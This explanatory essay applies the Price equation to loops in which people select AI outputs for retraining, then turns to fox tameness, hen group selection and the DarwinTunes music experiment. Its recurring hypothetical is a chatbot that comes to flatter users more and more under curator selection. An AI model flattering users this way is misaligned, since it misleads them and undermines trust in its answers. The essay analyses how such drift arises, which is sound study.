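# What Repeated Human Selection of Model Outputs Optimizes Across Model Generations

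## How the Price equation describes a retraining loop

A retraining loop is a cycle in which an AI model produces outputs, people or programs select some of them, and developers train the next model on the selected outputs or to produce outputs like them. The selection may be made by chatbot users who press a thumbs-up button, programmers who keep one suggested line of code and delete another, paid raters who compare answers, or automatic filters that discard outputs that score too low. The curator is the person or program that selects, and a generation is one turn of the loop, from one trained model to the next.

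It is usually clear what one round of selection favours, but harder to tell what many rounds favour. Curators pick whole outputs, so one who picks a reply for its clear explanation also picks its length, its tone and any compliments in it. Training then weakens some of these properties and exaggerates others, and curators make their next picks from the retrained model's outputs. After several generations, the model may have changed in ways no curator intended. To find out what the loop optimizes, we need to know which properties of the outputs increase or decrease, by how much, and at which step.

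The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, divides the change in the average value of a property in a population into two parts. One part is due to which members left descendants, and the other is due to how the descendants differ from their parents. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) gave the first version, a formula for how a gene's frequency changes from parents to offspring. A second paper, in 1972, extended the formula to any measurable property of any population.

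### One turn of the loop

A language model, the kind behind chatbots, assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a curt reply on one try and a long, complimentary one on the next. Curators choose among these replies, and their choices become training data.

Developers can use the record in several ways. In supervised finetuning, they train the model further on the picked texts, which makes those texts and similar ones more probable. Where people can judge only a small share of the outputs, developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people will favour. It can score millions of outputs that no person reads, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In preference optimization, developers train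 the model without a separate reward model, using pairs of outputs, one favoured and one rejected, to make the favoured output more probable relative to the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning and preference optimization usually include a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move further from those of the starting model. Without it, training can lead the model to produce strange, badly written text that still scores well.

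A trait is any property of an output that one can score, such as its length in words, whether it flatters the user, or whether it ends with a goodbye. For a yes-or-no trait, yes is 1 and no is 0, so the average score is the share of outputs that have the trait.

### The equation, line by line

Suppose the current model produces N outputs. Output i has a trait score, zᵢ, and a weight in training the next model, wᵢ. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 if people picked the output and 0 otherwise. The averages of z and w over all N outputs are z̄ and w̄. The fitness of output i is wᵢ/w̄, so an output with fitness 2 counts twice as much in training as the average output.

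E( ) means the average over all N outputs, and Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the covariance of weight and trait. The covariance is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to get more weight, negative when they tend to get less, and zero when there is no such tendency.

Let zᵢ′ be the average trait score of the next model's outputs that descend from output i, and let Δzᵢ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ be the difference between offspring and parent. The derivation assumes that we can trace descent, as we can with foxes. Descent is a dubious notion for a language model's outputs, and the last part of this section discusses that problem.

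Before picking, each output makes up 1/N of the pool. After picking, output i makes up wᵢ/(Nw̄) of the training material, and these shares add up to one. The average trait in the next generation, z̄′, is the offspring's scores weighted by the shares, so the change in the average is

Δz̄ = z̄′ − z̄ = Σ (wᵢ/Nw̄) zᵢ′ − z̄

where Σ means the sum over all N outputs. Replace each offspring score by the parent's score plus the difference:

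Δz̄ = Σ (wᵢ/Nw̄)(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − z̄

Separate the two parts of the sum:

Δz̄ = [Σ (wᵢ/Nw̄) zᵢ − z̄] + Σ (wᵢ/Nw̄) Δzᵢ

A sum over all outputs divided by N is an average, so the bracket equals E(wz)/w̄ − z̄, which is [E(wz) − w̄z̄]/w̄. Its numerator is the covariance. The last sum is E(wΔz)/w̄. Hence

**Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄**

The Price equation follows from definitions and algebra alone, so it is exact for whatever happened in a generation, but forecasting the next one requires further assumptions. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020), which sets out the same steps, points out that the equation doesn't assume a straight-line relation between trait and fitness, even though people associate covariance with straight lines.

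The first term is the selection effect, and the second is the transmission effect. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) defines the transmission effect to include every cause of change other than selection, even a stroke of lightning or a new source of food. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) distinguishes changes in transmission that make offspring more varied without moving their average from changes that consistently move the average in one direction. The second kind, called transmission bias, can work with selection or against it.

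The equation also applies outside genetics. Price (1970) gave the example of a university course in which students with higher IQs are more likely to pass. If nobody's IQ changes during the course, the covariance term gives the whole difference in mean IQ between those who enter and those who pass. If the course changes students' IQs, the second term is also needed.

### Measuring it with three averages

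The equation is easy to apply because each of its terms is a difference between two averages. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) illustrates this with a grocer's three apples, of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5. A shopper takes the best one, so the average in the basket is 0.9 and selection has added 0.4. If the shopper's rough handling also lowers the quality of every apple by 0.05, the basket's average is 0.85. Handling has then contributed −0.05, and the total change is +0.35.

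In a retraining loop, the selection effect is the trait's weighted average among the outputs that curators picked, minus its average among all outputs that the current model produced. The transmission effect is the trait's average among the next model's outputs, minus its weighted average among the picked outputs.

Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 20% of its replies, and curators pick 30% of the flattering replies and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 replies, 200 flatter and 800 do not, so curators pick 60 flattering replies and 160 plain ones. Flattering replies make up 27.3% of the picked set, so the selection effect is 27.3 − 20 = +7.3 percentage points. Developers train the next model on the 220 picked replies, and it flatters in 24% of its own replies. The transmission effect is 24 − 27.3 = −3.3 points, and the net change is +4.0 points.

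The covariance gives the same answer. The average weight w̄ is 220/1,000 = 0.22. The average of weight times trait is 60/1,000 = 0.06, since only the picked flattering replies score 1 on both. The covariance is therefore 0.06 − 0.22 × 0.20 = 0.016, and dividing it by w̄ gives 0.016/0.22 ≈ 0.073.

The comparison is fair only if the two models answer the same mix of questions and the same scorer judges all three sets by the same standard. Otherwise, a change in what users ask or in what the scorer counts as flattery becomes part of the transmission effect and looks like an effect of training. The transmission effect also includes the influence of reference data, which is data from outside the loop, usually made by people, that developers mix in at each generation. Suppose that a fifth of the training material in the flattery example consists of human-written replies, of which 10% flatter. The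 mixture then flatters at a rate of 23.8%. Dilution accounts for −3.5 points, and the model, at 24%, reproduces its training material almost perfectly, adding only +0.2 points. The transmission effect is still −3.3 points, but the cause is now dilution rather than a model that imitates its examples badly. Biologists have the same problem with immigrants, which have no ancestors in the population under study. Frank's 2012 review describes an extension of the equation, due to Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith, that adds a separate term for immigrants.

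Outputs can also change a good deal while their average stays the same. Curators who dislike both very short and very long replies may remove the extremes without changing the average length. To capture this kind of change, Mann describes using each member's squared distance from the average as the trait. The mean of that trait is the variance, a measure of spread, so the equation accounts for the change in variety just as it does for the change in flattery.

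Each generation starts from the average at which the last one ended, so the change over ten generations is the sum of ten selection effects and ten transmission effects. When selection and transmission oppose each other, the trait settles where their effects cancel. Frank's 2011 article works through the textbook case of a harmful gene variant that mutation creates at a rate μ and selection removes with strength s. The variant persists at a frequency of μ/s. Frank concludes that the relative strength of the two forces shifts as the population changes.

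The flattery example behaves the same way once each step has a rule. If curators keep their 1.5-to-1 preference and every round of training removes the same 3.3 points, flattery rises until about 89% of replies flatter. At that level, so few plain replies remain that picking adds only 3.3 points a round, which training then removes. With the same curators and training, a chatbot that started below about 7% would eventually stop flattering, because it would produce too few flattering replies for the curators' preference to offset the loss from training.

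### What selection needs

According to Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the most cited short statement of the requirements for evolution by natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. The core requirements are variation, differences in fitness, and heredity. A retraining loop meets them when outputs differ in the trait, people pick some versions of the trait more often than others, and training passes on at least some of the difference to the next model.

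The first two appear in the covariance term. Gardner explains that the covariance equals the slope of the best straight line relating fitness to the trait, times the variance of the trait. If either factor is zero, so is the selection effect. In the flattery example, the fitness of a flattering reply is 0.30/0.22 = 1.36 and that of a plain reply is 0.20/0.22 = 0.91. The slope is the difference, 0.455. The variance of a yes-or-no trait with a share of 20% is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The product of the slope and the variance is the same 7.3 points as before.

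The same preference can produce very different amounts of selection. If curators always pick flattering replies 1.5 times as often as others, one round of selection raises the share of flattering replies by 1.0 percentage point when that share starts at 2%, by 10 points when it starts at 50%, and by 1.6 points when it starts at 95%. If none of the replies are flattering, the selection effect is zero. Flattery could still enter through training or reference data, but that would count as transmission.

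Suppose instead that replies vary and curators pick without regard to flattery or anything correlated with it. The covariance is then zero apart from chance. But a covariance can arise even if no one cares about the trait. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* makes the general point that a trait and fitness may both be effects of a common cause. If warm replies tend to flatter, curators who reward warmth will raise flattery even if they never notice it, an effect breeders call a correlated response.

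The common cause may be the type of question. Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 30% of its replies about their poems and 10% of its replies about plumbing, with equal numbers of each. Users give a thumbs-up to 30% of the poem replies and 20% of the plumbing replies, whether or not the reply flatters. Flattery then appears in 22% of the picked replies, against 20% overall, which gives a selection effect of +2 points even though no user preferred a flattering reply to a plain one. A model that faithfully imitates the picked replies still flatters in 30% of replies about poems and 10% of replies about plumbing. If the mix of questions stays the same, the next average is 20% again, so the transmission effect is −2 points. Comparing outputs only with others written for the same question removes this apparent selection for flattery.

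The remaining requirement is inheritance. If developers discarded the picked replies and trained on something else, and the next model again flattered 20% of the time, the selection effect would still be +7.3, but the transmission effect would be −7.3 and the flattery rate would not change. Animal breeders express this with the breeder's equation, R = Sh². S is the selection differential (how far the chosen parents exceed the whole herd), h² is heritability (the share of that advantage that offspring inherit), and R is the resulting change in the next generation. Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, derives it from the Price equation and warns against dropping the transmission term when the trait is a visible characteristic, since imperfect heritability often makes that term large. In the flattery example, R/S is 4.0/7.3, or about 0.55, so a little over half of the selected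 increase in flattery reached the next model.

The transmission effect can also be positive. A model finetuned on flattering replies to poets may start flattering plumbers too, and preference optimization can push a model well past its favoured examples by moving it away from the rejected ones. If the next model had flattered in 30% of its replies, the transmission effect would have been +2.7 and the ratio 1.4.

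### Luck in the picking

The covariance term combines the effects of raters' taste and chance because it uses the weights that outputs actually received. Some of those weights result from a rater's good mood or a small sample. As Queller notes, the term that biologists usually read as selection technically includes drift, or change by chance. Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, explains that the equation is exact only in hindsight, when reproduction is over and every individual's fitness is known.

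The effect of chance on which replies get picked depends mostly on the number of picks. Suppose curators choose 220 of the 1,000 replies blindly. The flattering share of the picked set will typically differ from 20% by about 2.4 points (one standard deviation), so a measured effect of +7.3 points is unlikely to be luck. If they choose 22 replies out of 100, the typical difference is 7.6 points, and the same +7.3 could easily be luck rather than a taste for flattery. With millions of ratings, chance has almost no effect on the average, although its effect can still be large for a trait that appears in only a few outputs.

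Gardner describes how to exclude chance by replacing the fitness each member happened to achieve with its expected fitness, the average over everything that might have happened. In a retraining loop, the equivalent is each output's probability of being picked, which developers can estimate by showing the same outputs to many curators. The covariance then measures only systematic preference.

Chance also enters after selection, through the random order of training examples and the random sampling of the next model's outputs. Both belong to the transmission effect. Price treated genetics similarly. He placed the effect of chance in which of a parent's genes reach its offspring in the second term, and expected it to average out to zero.

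### Two meanings of fitness

So far, an output's fitness has meant the weight that selection gives it in the next round's training data. Transmission has covered everything training then does to the trait, including imitation errors and generalization to new questions. There is also a second convention, under which the same events look different.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) define the fitness of a question-reply pair as its probability after a training step divided by its probability before the step. A reply that has become 1.2 times as probable has a fitness of 1.2. These ratios average exactly 1 over the old model's outputs, provided that the new model produces nothing that was impossible for the old one, so w̄ drops out of the formula.

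Under this definition, a reply's descendant is the same text with a new probability. If a trait depends only on the text, as flattery does here, a reply's trait score cannot change between generations, so Δzᵢ is zero for every reply and the transmission effect is zero by definition. The transmission effect can be nonzero for traits measured inside the model, such as the strength of some internal activity while the model processes the text, because training can change how the model represents the same words.

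In the flattery example, flattering replies went from 20% to 24% of the chatbot's output, so their average fitness in the new sense is 24/20 = 1.2, and that of plain replies is 76/80 = 0.95. The covariance is 0.20 × 1.2 − 0.20 = 0.04, which equals the whole net change, so all of the change now counts as selection.

| | Fitness as being picked | Fitness as change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Selection effect | +7.3 points | +4.0 points |
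| Transmission effect | −3.3 points | 0 |
| Net change | +4.0 points | +4.0 points |

Both columns are valid. The first separates the effect of the curators' choices from the effect of training, and its selection effect can be calculated before training starts from the outputs and the record of picks alone. The second requires the probabilities that both models give to the same texts, which outsiders rarely have. It suits reinforcement learning, where there may be no picked set in the usual sense: the model produces a group of replies, each gets a score, and training makes some more likely and others less likely. Making a reply less likely would take a negative weight in the first column, which its definition of fitness as a share of the training material does not allow. In the second column, the reply has a ratio below 1.

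The two conventions differ most clearly in how they treat the drift penalty. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) applies the Price equation to many learning algorithms and, like Soubki and colleagues, defines fitness as the actual change in frequency. Frank notes that a constraint may keep frequencies from moving as far as performance alone would take them, in which case fitness and performance differ. A penalty for drifting from the starting model is such a constraint. If fitness means being picked, a strong penalty leaves the selection effect at +7.3 and makes transmission more negative. The penalty shrinks the selection effect if fitness means the change in probability, because the fitness values already include it.

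So a result like "transmission was zero" may be a finding that training was faithful, or it may follow from how fitness is defined. From here on, fitness means being picked, except where a study uses the second convention.

### Replies without parents

The quantities zᵢ′ and Δzᵢ in the derivation cannot be measured for a single output, because no one can trace a chatbot's reply to particular parent texts the way a breeder can compare a fox cub with its two parents. Each selected text slightly changes the same model parameters, and the next model uses all of them to write every reply.

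The equation still applies because it does not require true parentage. Frank's 2012 review allows a descendant to belong in fractions to several ancestors and notes that the assignment can even be arbitrary. For instance, every picked reply can be assigned the same offspring, an average reply from the next model. In the flattery example, that offspring scores 0.24. The difference between offspring and parent scores is 0.24 − 1 = −0.76 for the 60 flattering replies and +0.24 for the 160 plain ones. The average over all 220 is −0.033, the transmission effect found earlier. Any other assignment that keeps the same training weights gives the same result, because the assignment does not change the average of the next model's outputs.

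Only that total is meaningful. A breeder can ask whether spotted foxes breed truer than plain ones, but there is no equivalent way to ask whether flattering replies passed on their style more faithfully than plain replies did. Developers could retrain without some of the picked replies and see what changes, but this would measure the effect of removing them from a particular pool, which would depend on everything else in that pool.

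Pooling also rules out another way of dividing the change. The alternative form in Frank's review is Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz), which pairs fitness with the offspring's trait and averages the parent-offspring differences over all parents without weighting them by fitness. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers it because selection does not influence its second term. This form works for animals whose offspring can be identified, but in a retraining loop its result depends on the offspring we imagine for each reply. If we assign every reply, picked or not, the same average offspring, the selection term is zero and the transmission term is +4.0, even though curators picked flattery 1.5 times as often.

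## What fox and hen breeders got besides the trait they chose

Correlated responses are changes in one trait caused by selection on another. Animal breeding experiments are a good place to look for them because breeders know each animal's parents and can keep unselected animals for comparison. Even so, the best-known example is still disputed.

### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk, Siberia. Many domestic mammals have spotted coats, floppy ears or curled tails, which are rare in their wild relatives. Belyaev thought selection for tameness had produced these features. Tameness depends on hormones and brain chemistry, and the genes that regulate them also affect how an embryo develops, so breeding from the tamest animals might also change their descendants' bodies.

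*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the first 40 years of the fox experiment. The founders were 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter tested each pup monthly from the age of one month to six or seven months, offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The foxes got a final score at sexual maturity. The lowest class fled or bit, the middle class tolerated petting, and the top class wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation the team had to add an "elite" class for foxes that sought people out and licked them. In later years the team bred from at most 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. It did not train the foxes, so that any change in tameness would come from breeding.

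Elite foxes made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% of the population by 1999. White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had shorter legs and tails, or jaws that did not meet properly. The selected foxes also matured about a month earlier than others. After 12 generations, their blood levels of stress hormones were little more than half those of a control group.

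### The dispute over the foxes

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s. Farmers there deliberately selected for white markings. Some adult foxes had floppy ears, and a 1922 photograph shows a fur promoter holding a fox in his arms. In the popular version of the story, Belyaev started with wild foxes and gave them the features of dogs within ten generations.

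Trut had already reported that the founders were farm foxes and were tamer than wild foxes. *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (2024), which Trut co-wrote, dates the first record of captive-bred foxes, in Atlantic Canada, to 1896.

This history rules out the claim that selection for tameness created the white patches. It leaves open whether selection made them more common, since selection works on variation that already exists. To settle that, we need to know how common each trait was at the start and how common it became in foxes of the same stock that nobody selected for tameness. Lord and colleagues give these frequencies:

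| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Most retellings of the fox experiment mention floppy ears, but these were almost as common in foxes that weren't selected for tameness. White patches and curled tails were about ten times as common in the selected foxes, and that difference needs an explanation.

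Chance is one possible explanation for the other traits. When only a few males father each generation, a gene carried by one very tame male can spread even if it doesn't affect tameness. The foxes had also been through three bottlenecks, on the island, on export to Russia and at the start of the experiment. Lord and colleagues conclude that chance alone could explain even large genetic differences between the two populations. Trut considered a related objection, that inbreeding had exposed hidden recessive genes, and rejected it because the team had kept inbreeding low and some of the new traits were dominant. But dominant genes can also spread by chance. Breeding several tame lines separately from the same stock would have been a better test, because chance would be unlikely to make all of them spotted.

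Another test is whether tamer foxes in the selected population are more likely to have white patches. Lord and colleagues found no data on this for foxes, and in rats bred for tameness, white spotting and low fear were not associated in genetic crosses. There is better evidence linking tameness to the timing of breeding. An early study from the experiment found that less fearful foxes bred earlier in the year, and that foxes that grew more fearful with age stopped breeding early. Stress suppresses reproduction in captivity, so calmer foxes may breed earlier simply because they are less stressed.

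Other researchers objected to Lord and colleagues' wider conclusion that the "domestication syndrome", a shared set of traits in domestic animals, lacks support. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins but called the criteria too restrictive because they exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain size does not rescue domestication syndrome*, answered that the burden of proof lies with those who say the syndrome exists. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, and Trut's group also published replies. In the foxes, the frequencies show that white patches and curled tails became more common alongside tameness, but not that selection for tameness caused this.

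### Predicting a response in several traits

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, predicts the response to selection on one trait, R, by multiplying heritability, h², by the chosen parents' advantage, S. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) uses an equivalent form that multiplies the intensity of selection, the accuracy with which the breeder identifies good genes, and the genetic standard deviation.

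Trut's team estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes react to an experimenter. Suppose tameness follows a bell curve and breeders use the tamest 5% of males and 20% of females. The fathers then average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the mothers 1.40, so the parents' average advantage, S, is 1.73. If the heritability, h², is 0.35, the expected gain, R, is about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. Rapid taming is therefore unsurprising, since that adds up to about six standard deviations over ten generations if nothing else changes.

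With several traits, the equation becomes

**Δz = Gβ**

Here Δz is the list of changes in the trait averages. β, the selection gradient, lists how much relative fitness rises with each unit of a trait when the other traits stay the same. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. A covariance in G is positive when the genes that raise one trait tend to raise the other, either because the same genes affect both or because animals tend to inherit the two sets of genes together. For two traits, the equation reads

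Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 1, their genetic covariance is 0.5, and breeders select only on the first, with a selection gradient of 0.4. The first trait rises by 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the second, though not selected for, rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, half as much.

To keep the second trait from changing, the breeders would have to select against it with a gradient of −0.2. The first trait would then rise by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so preventing the side effect would reduce the first trait's gain by a quarter.

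The chosen parents usually differ from the average in both traits, so it is hard to tell which trait the breeders were selecting. If non-genetic differences between animals add 1 to the variance of each trait and nothing to the covariance, the measured variances are 2 and the measured covariance is still 0.5. With the original gradients of 0.4 and 0, the chosen parents then exceed the average by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 in the first trait and by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in the second.

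Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, separated direct from indirect selection by regressing relative fitness on all the measured traits at once. In the example, the regression recovers the true gradients, 0.4 and 0. The method works only if the measurements include the trait under selection. Someone who measured only the second trait would get a slope of 0.2/2 = 0.1 and might conclude that the breeders wanted that trait.

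The single-trait equation would also give that person the wrong answer. With a heritability of 1/2, the equation predicts a response of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in the second trait, but the true response is 0.2. The prediction is too low because the correlation between the traits is 0.5 in the genes but only 0.25 in the measured animals.

In these terms, Belyaev's hypothesis is that tameness has a positive genetic covariance with white patches. Trut describes part of a possible mechanism. A gene called Star delays the movement of pigment-cell precursors in the embryo by about two days, which may kill some of them and leave white fur. This doesn't explain why tamer foxes should be more likely to carry the gene.

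### Hens chosen by the cage

Foxes in separate cages have little effect on one another's scores, but hens that share a cage can peck each other to death, so a hen's egg count depends partly on its cage-mates. In an experiment begun in 1982, Muir housed the daughters of each male together in cages and kept or rejected each family as a group (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). The birds had intact beaks, whereas egg farms often trim them to limit injuries.

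Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Eggs per hen housed, a count that includes hens that die early, rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of that gain came from hens living longer. The average hen lived 348 days of the year instead of 169, while the daily laying rate rose only from 52% to 68%.

Muir also kept an unselected line, but housed those hens one to a cage. In the last generation, 9.1% of them died, which shows how low mortality can be without cage-mates. This comparison doesn't rule out that conditions in the shared cages improved over the years.

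*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a later comparison that deals with this problem. It covered three lines, each kept in both single cages and 12-hen cages: Muir's selected hens, the unselected line, and a new sample of the commercial stock from which both had come. In the 20 years since the first sample, the company had continued to select hens for their individual output in single cages. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of Muir's hens in the 12-hen cages had died, compared with 54% of the unselected hens and 89% of the commercial ones. The commercial hens laid the most eggs in single cages, but Muir's hens laid the most in the 12-hen cages.

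The company had selected its hens in single cages, where they had no cage-mates to suppress, but many retellings describe a different experiment. In the introduction to an interview with Muir, ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), the biologist David Sloan Wilson writes that Muir bred from the most productive hen in each nine-hen cage and got a strain of bullies, because the best layer in each cage had succeeded by suppressing the others. If selection caused the extra deaths in the company's line, it did so through a correlated response, in which genes that raised a hen's output when it was alone also made it more dangerous to other hens. With only one commercial line, chance is again a possible explanation.

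### Selection between groups and within them

Wilson's version is still possible in principle, and the Price equation can show when it would happen. Suppose every cage holds the same number of hens. Let w be the number of offspring a hen leaves and z its trait score, and let W and Z be the averages of w and z in a cage. First treat the cages as the members of the population:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(WΔZ)

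ΔZ is the difference between the average offspring of a cage and the average hen in it. The same equation applies inside each cage k:

WₖΔZₖ = Covₖ(w, z) + Eₖ(wΔz)

Substitute this into the last term of the first equation and divide by w̄:

**Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z)/w̄ + E[Covₖ(w, z)]/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄**

The first term is selection between cages, the second is the average selection within cages, and the third is transmission.

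Two hypothetical cages hold four hens each. A peaceful hen among peaceful cage-mates lays 250 eggs a year. An aggressive hen lays 20 more but makes each of its cage-mates lay 50 fewer. Cage A has one aggressive hen, which lays 270 eggs while the others lay 200 each. Cage B has three aggressive hens, which lay 170 each while the peaceful one lays 100. In both cages the aggressive hens lay more than their peaceful cage-mates, but cage A averages 217.5 eggs per hen and cage B averages 152.5.

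Half of the eight hens are aggressive. If daughters inherit their mothers' temperament exactly, the transmission term for aggression is zero, and its share in the next generation depends on how the breeder picks the mothers:

| Mothers | Selection between cages | Selection within cages | Change in share of aggressive hens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hens in the better cage | −25 points | 0 | −25 points |
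| Best layer in each cage | 0 | +50 points | +50 points |
| All hens, in proportion to eggs laid | −4.4 points | +7.1 points | +2.7 points |

When the breeder takes the best layer from each cage, all the daughters are aggressive, and four of them in a cage lay 120 eggs each. The average before selection was 185, so breeding from the best layers cut egg production by about a third. If the trait is eggs laid, the chosen mothers averaged 220, so the selection effect is 220 − 185 = +35 and the transmission effect is 120 − 220 = −100. The transmission effect is negative because the daughters, who inherited their mothers' genes perfectly, live with more aggressive cage-mates than their mothers did.

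Ellen and colleagues define a hen's total breeding value as its genetic effect on its own output plus n − 1 times its genetic effect on each cage-mate's output, where n is the number of hens in the cage. For aggression in the example, that is 20 − 3 × 50 = −130 eggs. When the two effects have opposite signs, as here, choosing the best individuals from groups of unrelated animals can make the average worse. They cite an experiment on flour beetles in which individual selection for a larger population produced a smaller one.

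Selecting whole cages works only if the cages differ genetically. If each cage in the example had two aggressive hens, the cages would lay equally well and the term for selection between them would be zero. Housing sisters together, as Muir did, makes cages differ more.

Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, tested the effect of housing relatives together. They selected two lines of quail for body weight by the same statistical method, with 16 birds to a cage. Birds in one line lived with half-siblings, and those in the other lived with unrelated birds. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones.

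The gains from selecting whole groups may not last when groups mix. Muir told Wilson that a pig-breeding company had used the method and seen rapid improvements in welfare. New owners later got rid of the selected lines because the pigs lost fights with pigs from other lines.

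## DarwinTunes: music loops bred by listeners' ratings

DarwinTunes was an online experiment in which members of the public bred short pieces of electronic music by rating them. Robert MacCallum ran it at Imperial College London with the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and two colleagues. The music improved for several hundred generations and then stopped improving. MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) used the Price equation in *Evolution of music by public choice* to find out why.

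### How the loops bred

Each member of the population was an eight-second loop of sound with a small computer program as its genome. According to Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012), the team limited every loop to four bars of four beats and the 12-tone Western scale. They also used sine waves instead of recorded instruments, so that listeners would not reject a good tune because they disliked an instrument such as the accordion.

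New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct* describes how the loops were bred. The team began with two random loops, Adam and Eve, and let their descendants mix and mutate for 100 generations without human selection. This produced a varied starting population of 100 loops. Listeners then heard loops in random order and rated each on a five-point scale, from "I can't stand it" to "I love it", without seeing anyone else's ratings. Once 20 loops had ratings, the program deleted the worst ten and paired the best ten. Each pair produced four offspring, which mixed the parents' code and added random mutations. The 20 offspring then replaced all 20 rated loops, including their parents.

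By the time of the 2012 paper, 6,931 people had given 85,533 ratings over 2,513 generations, and DarwinTunes had produced 50,480 loops. Each generation added about 20 new loops and replaced only a fifth of the population, so the whole population turned over about 500 times.

Loops received only about 1.7 ratings each on average, so luck had a large part in which ones survived. Suppose half the variance in loops' scores reflects real differences in appeal and the other half who happened to be listening. If scores follow a bell curve, the better half of a batch scores 0.8 standard deviations above the batch average, but half of that lead is luck and would disappear if other people rated the same loops. Using the original scores as the trait would therefore overstate the selection effect, and the loss of that luck would then look like a failure of transmission. To avoid this, the trait has to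 be measured separately from the ratings that decided which loops bred.

### Testing whether the music improved

Another reason the live ratings were a poor guide to progress is that listeners heard each loop among others from the same period, so their standards could rise along with the music. Biologists who evolve bacteria avoid this problem by comparing the evolved strain directly with its ancestors. Similarly, the DarwinTunes team drew 2,000 loops at random from the population's whole history and asked people to rate them. The raters did not know which generation a loop came from, according to Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection*. Average appeal rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off.

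The team also used music-analysis software to measure the loops' chord clarity (how closely the notes match the chords of Western music) and rhythmic complexity. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that both features were associated with higher appeal and levelled off at about the same time as appeal.

To check whether listeners had caused the rise, the team let other populations breed through mixing and mutation alone, with no human choice. By generation 100, the selected populations had much clearer chords and more complex rhythms than the unselected ones.

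It is less clear whether listeners were responding to both features. According to a summary by the BEACON Center, a group of researchers who study evolution, the two were highly correlated. Some of the rise in one may therefore have come from selection on the other, or both may have risen with a third quality that the software did not measure.

In a separate experiment at Cardiff University, Sidorov, Hawkins and colleagues bred single-line melodies by popular vote. The melodies became more consonant and kept more closely to the notes of one scale, which gives some support to the result on chords. They also became less complex, so popular choice does not make every aspect of music more complex.

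### Why the improvement stopped

The loops plateaued before reaching the combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity that the team estimated would appeal most to listeners. This is evidence against the simplest explanation for the plateau, that the loops had become as good as listeners wanted. MacCallum drew a comparison along the lines of that explanation when he told Inside Science about reptiles that have barely changed in 100 million years, probably because they had no need to.

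The Price equation tests the explanation more directly. In each batch of 20 rated loops, the ten winners form pairs, and each pair has four offspring. Each winner therefore counts as having two descendants, and each loser has none. The average is one, so a loop's relative fitness is either 2 or 0. For a trait such as chord clarity, the equation's selection effect compares the ten winners with all 20 rated loops, and its transmission effect compares the 20 offspring with the ten winners.

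In their abstract, MacCallum and colleagues attributed the plateau "mostly" to a decrease in the fidelity of transmission. Listeners went on picking better loops, but the offspring of those loops increasingly failed to inherit what had made them better. If listeners had become satisfied or indifferent, the selection effect would have fallen towards zero, though it may still have weakened somewhat.

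A made-up example shows how this can stop progress. Suppose random noise scores 0 for musical quality, the winners always score 5 points above their batch, and breeding destroys a tenth of the winners' quality.

| Average of the batch | Selection effect | Transmission effect | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | −0.5 | +4.5 |
| 20 | +5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| 45 | +5 | −5 | 0 |

The listeners are equally choosy in all three rows, so the selection effect stays the same while the loss from breeding grows. Quality stops rising at 45 because the winners, at 50, are now good enough for breeding to remove 5 points. In the flattery example, by contrast, the loss from training stayed the same and the selection effect shrank until it matched the loss.

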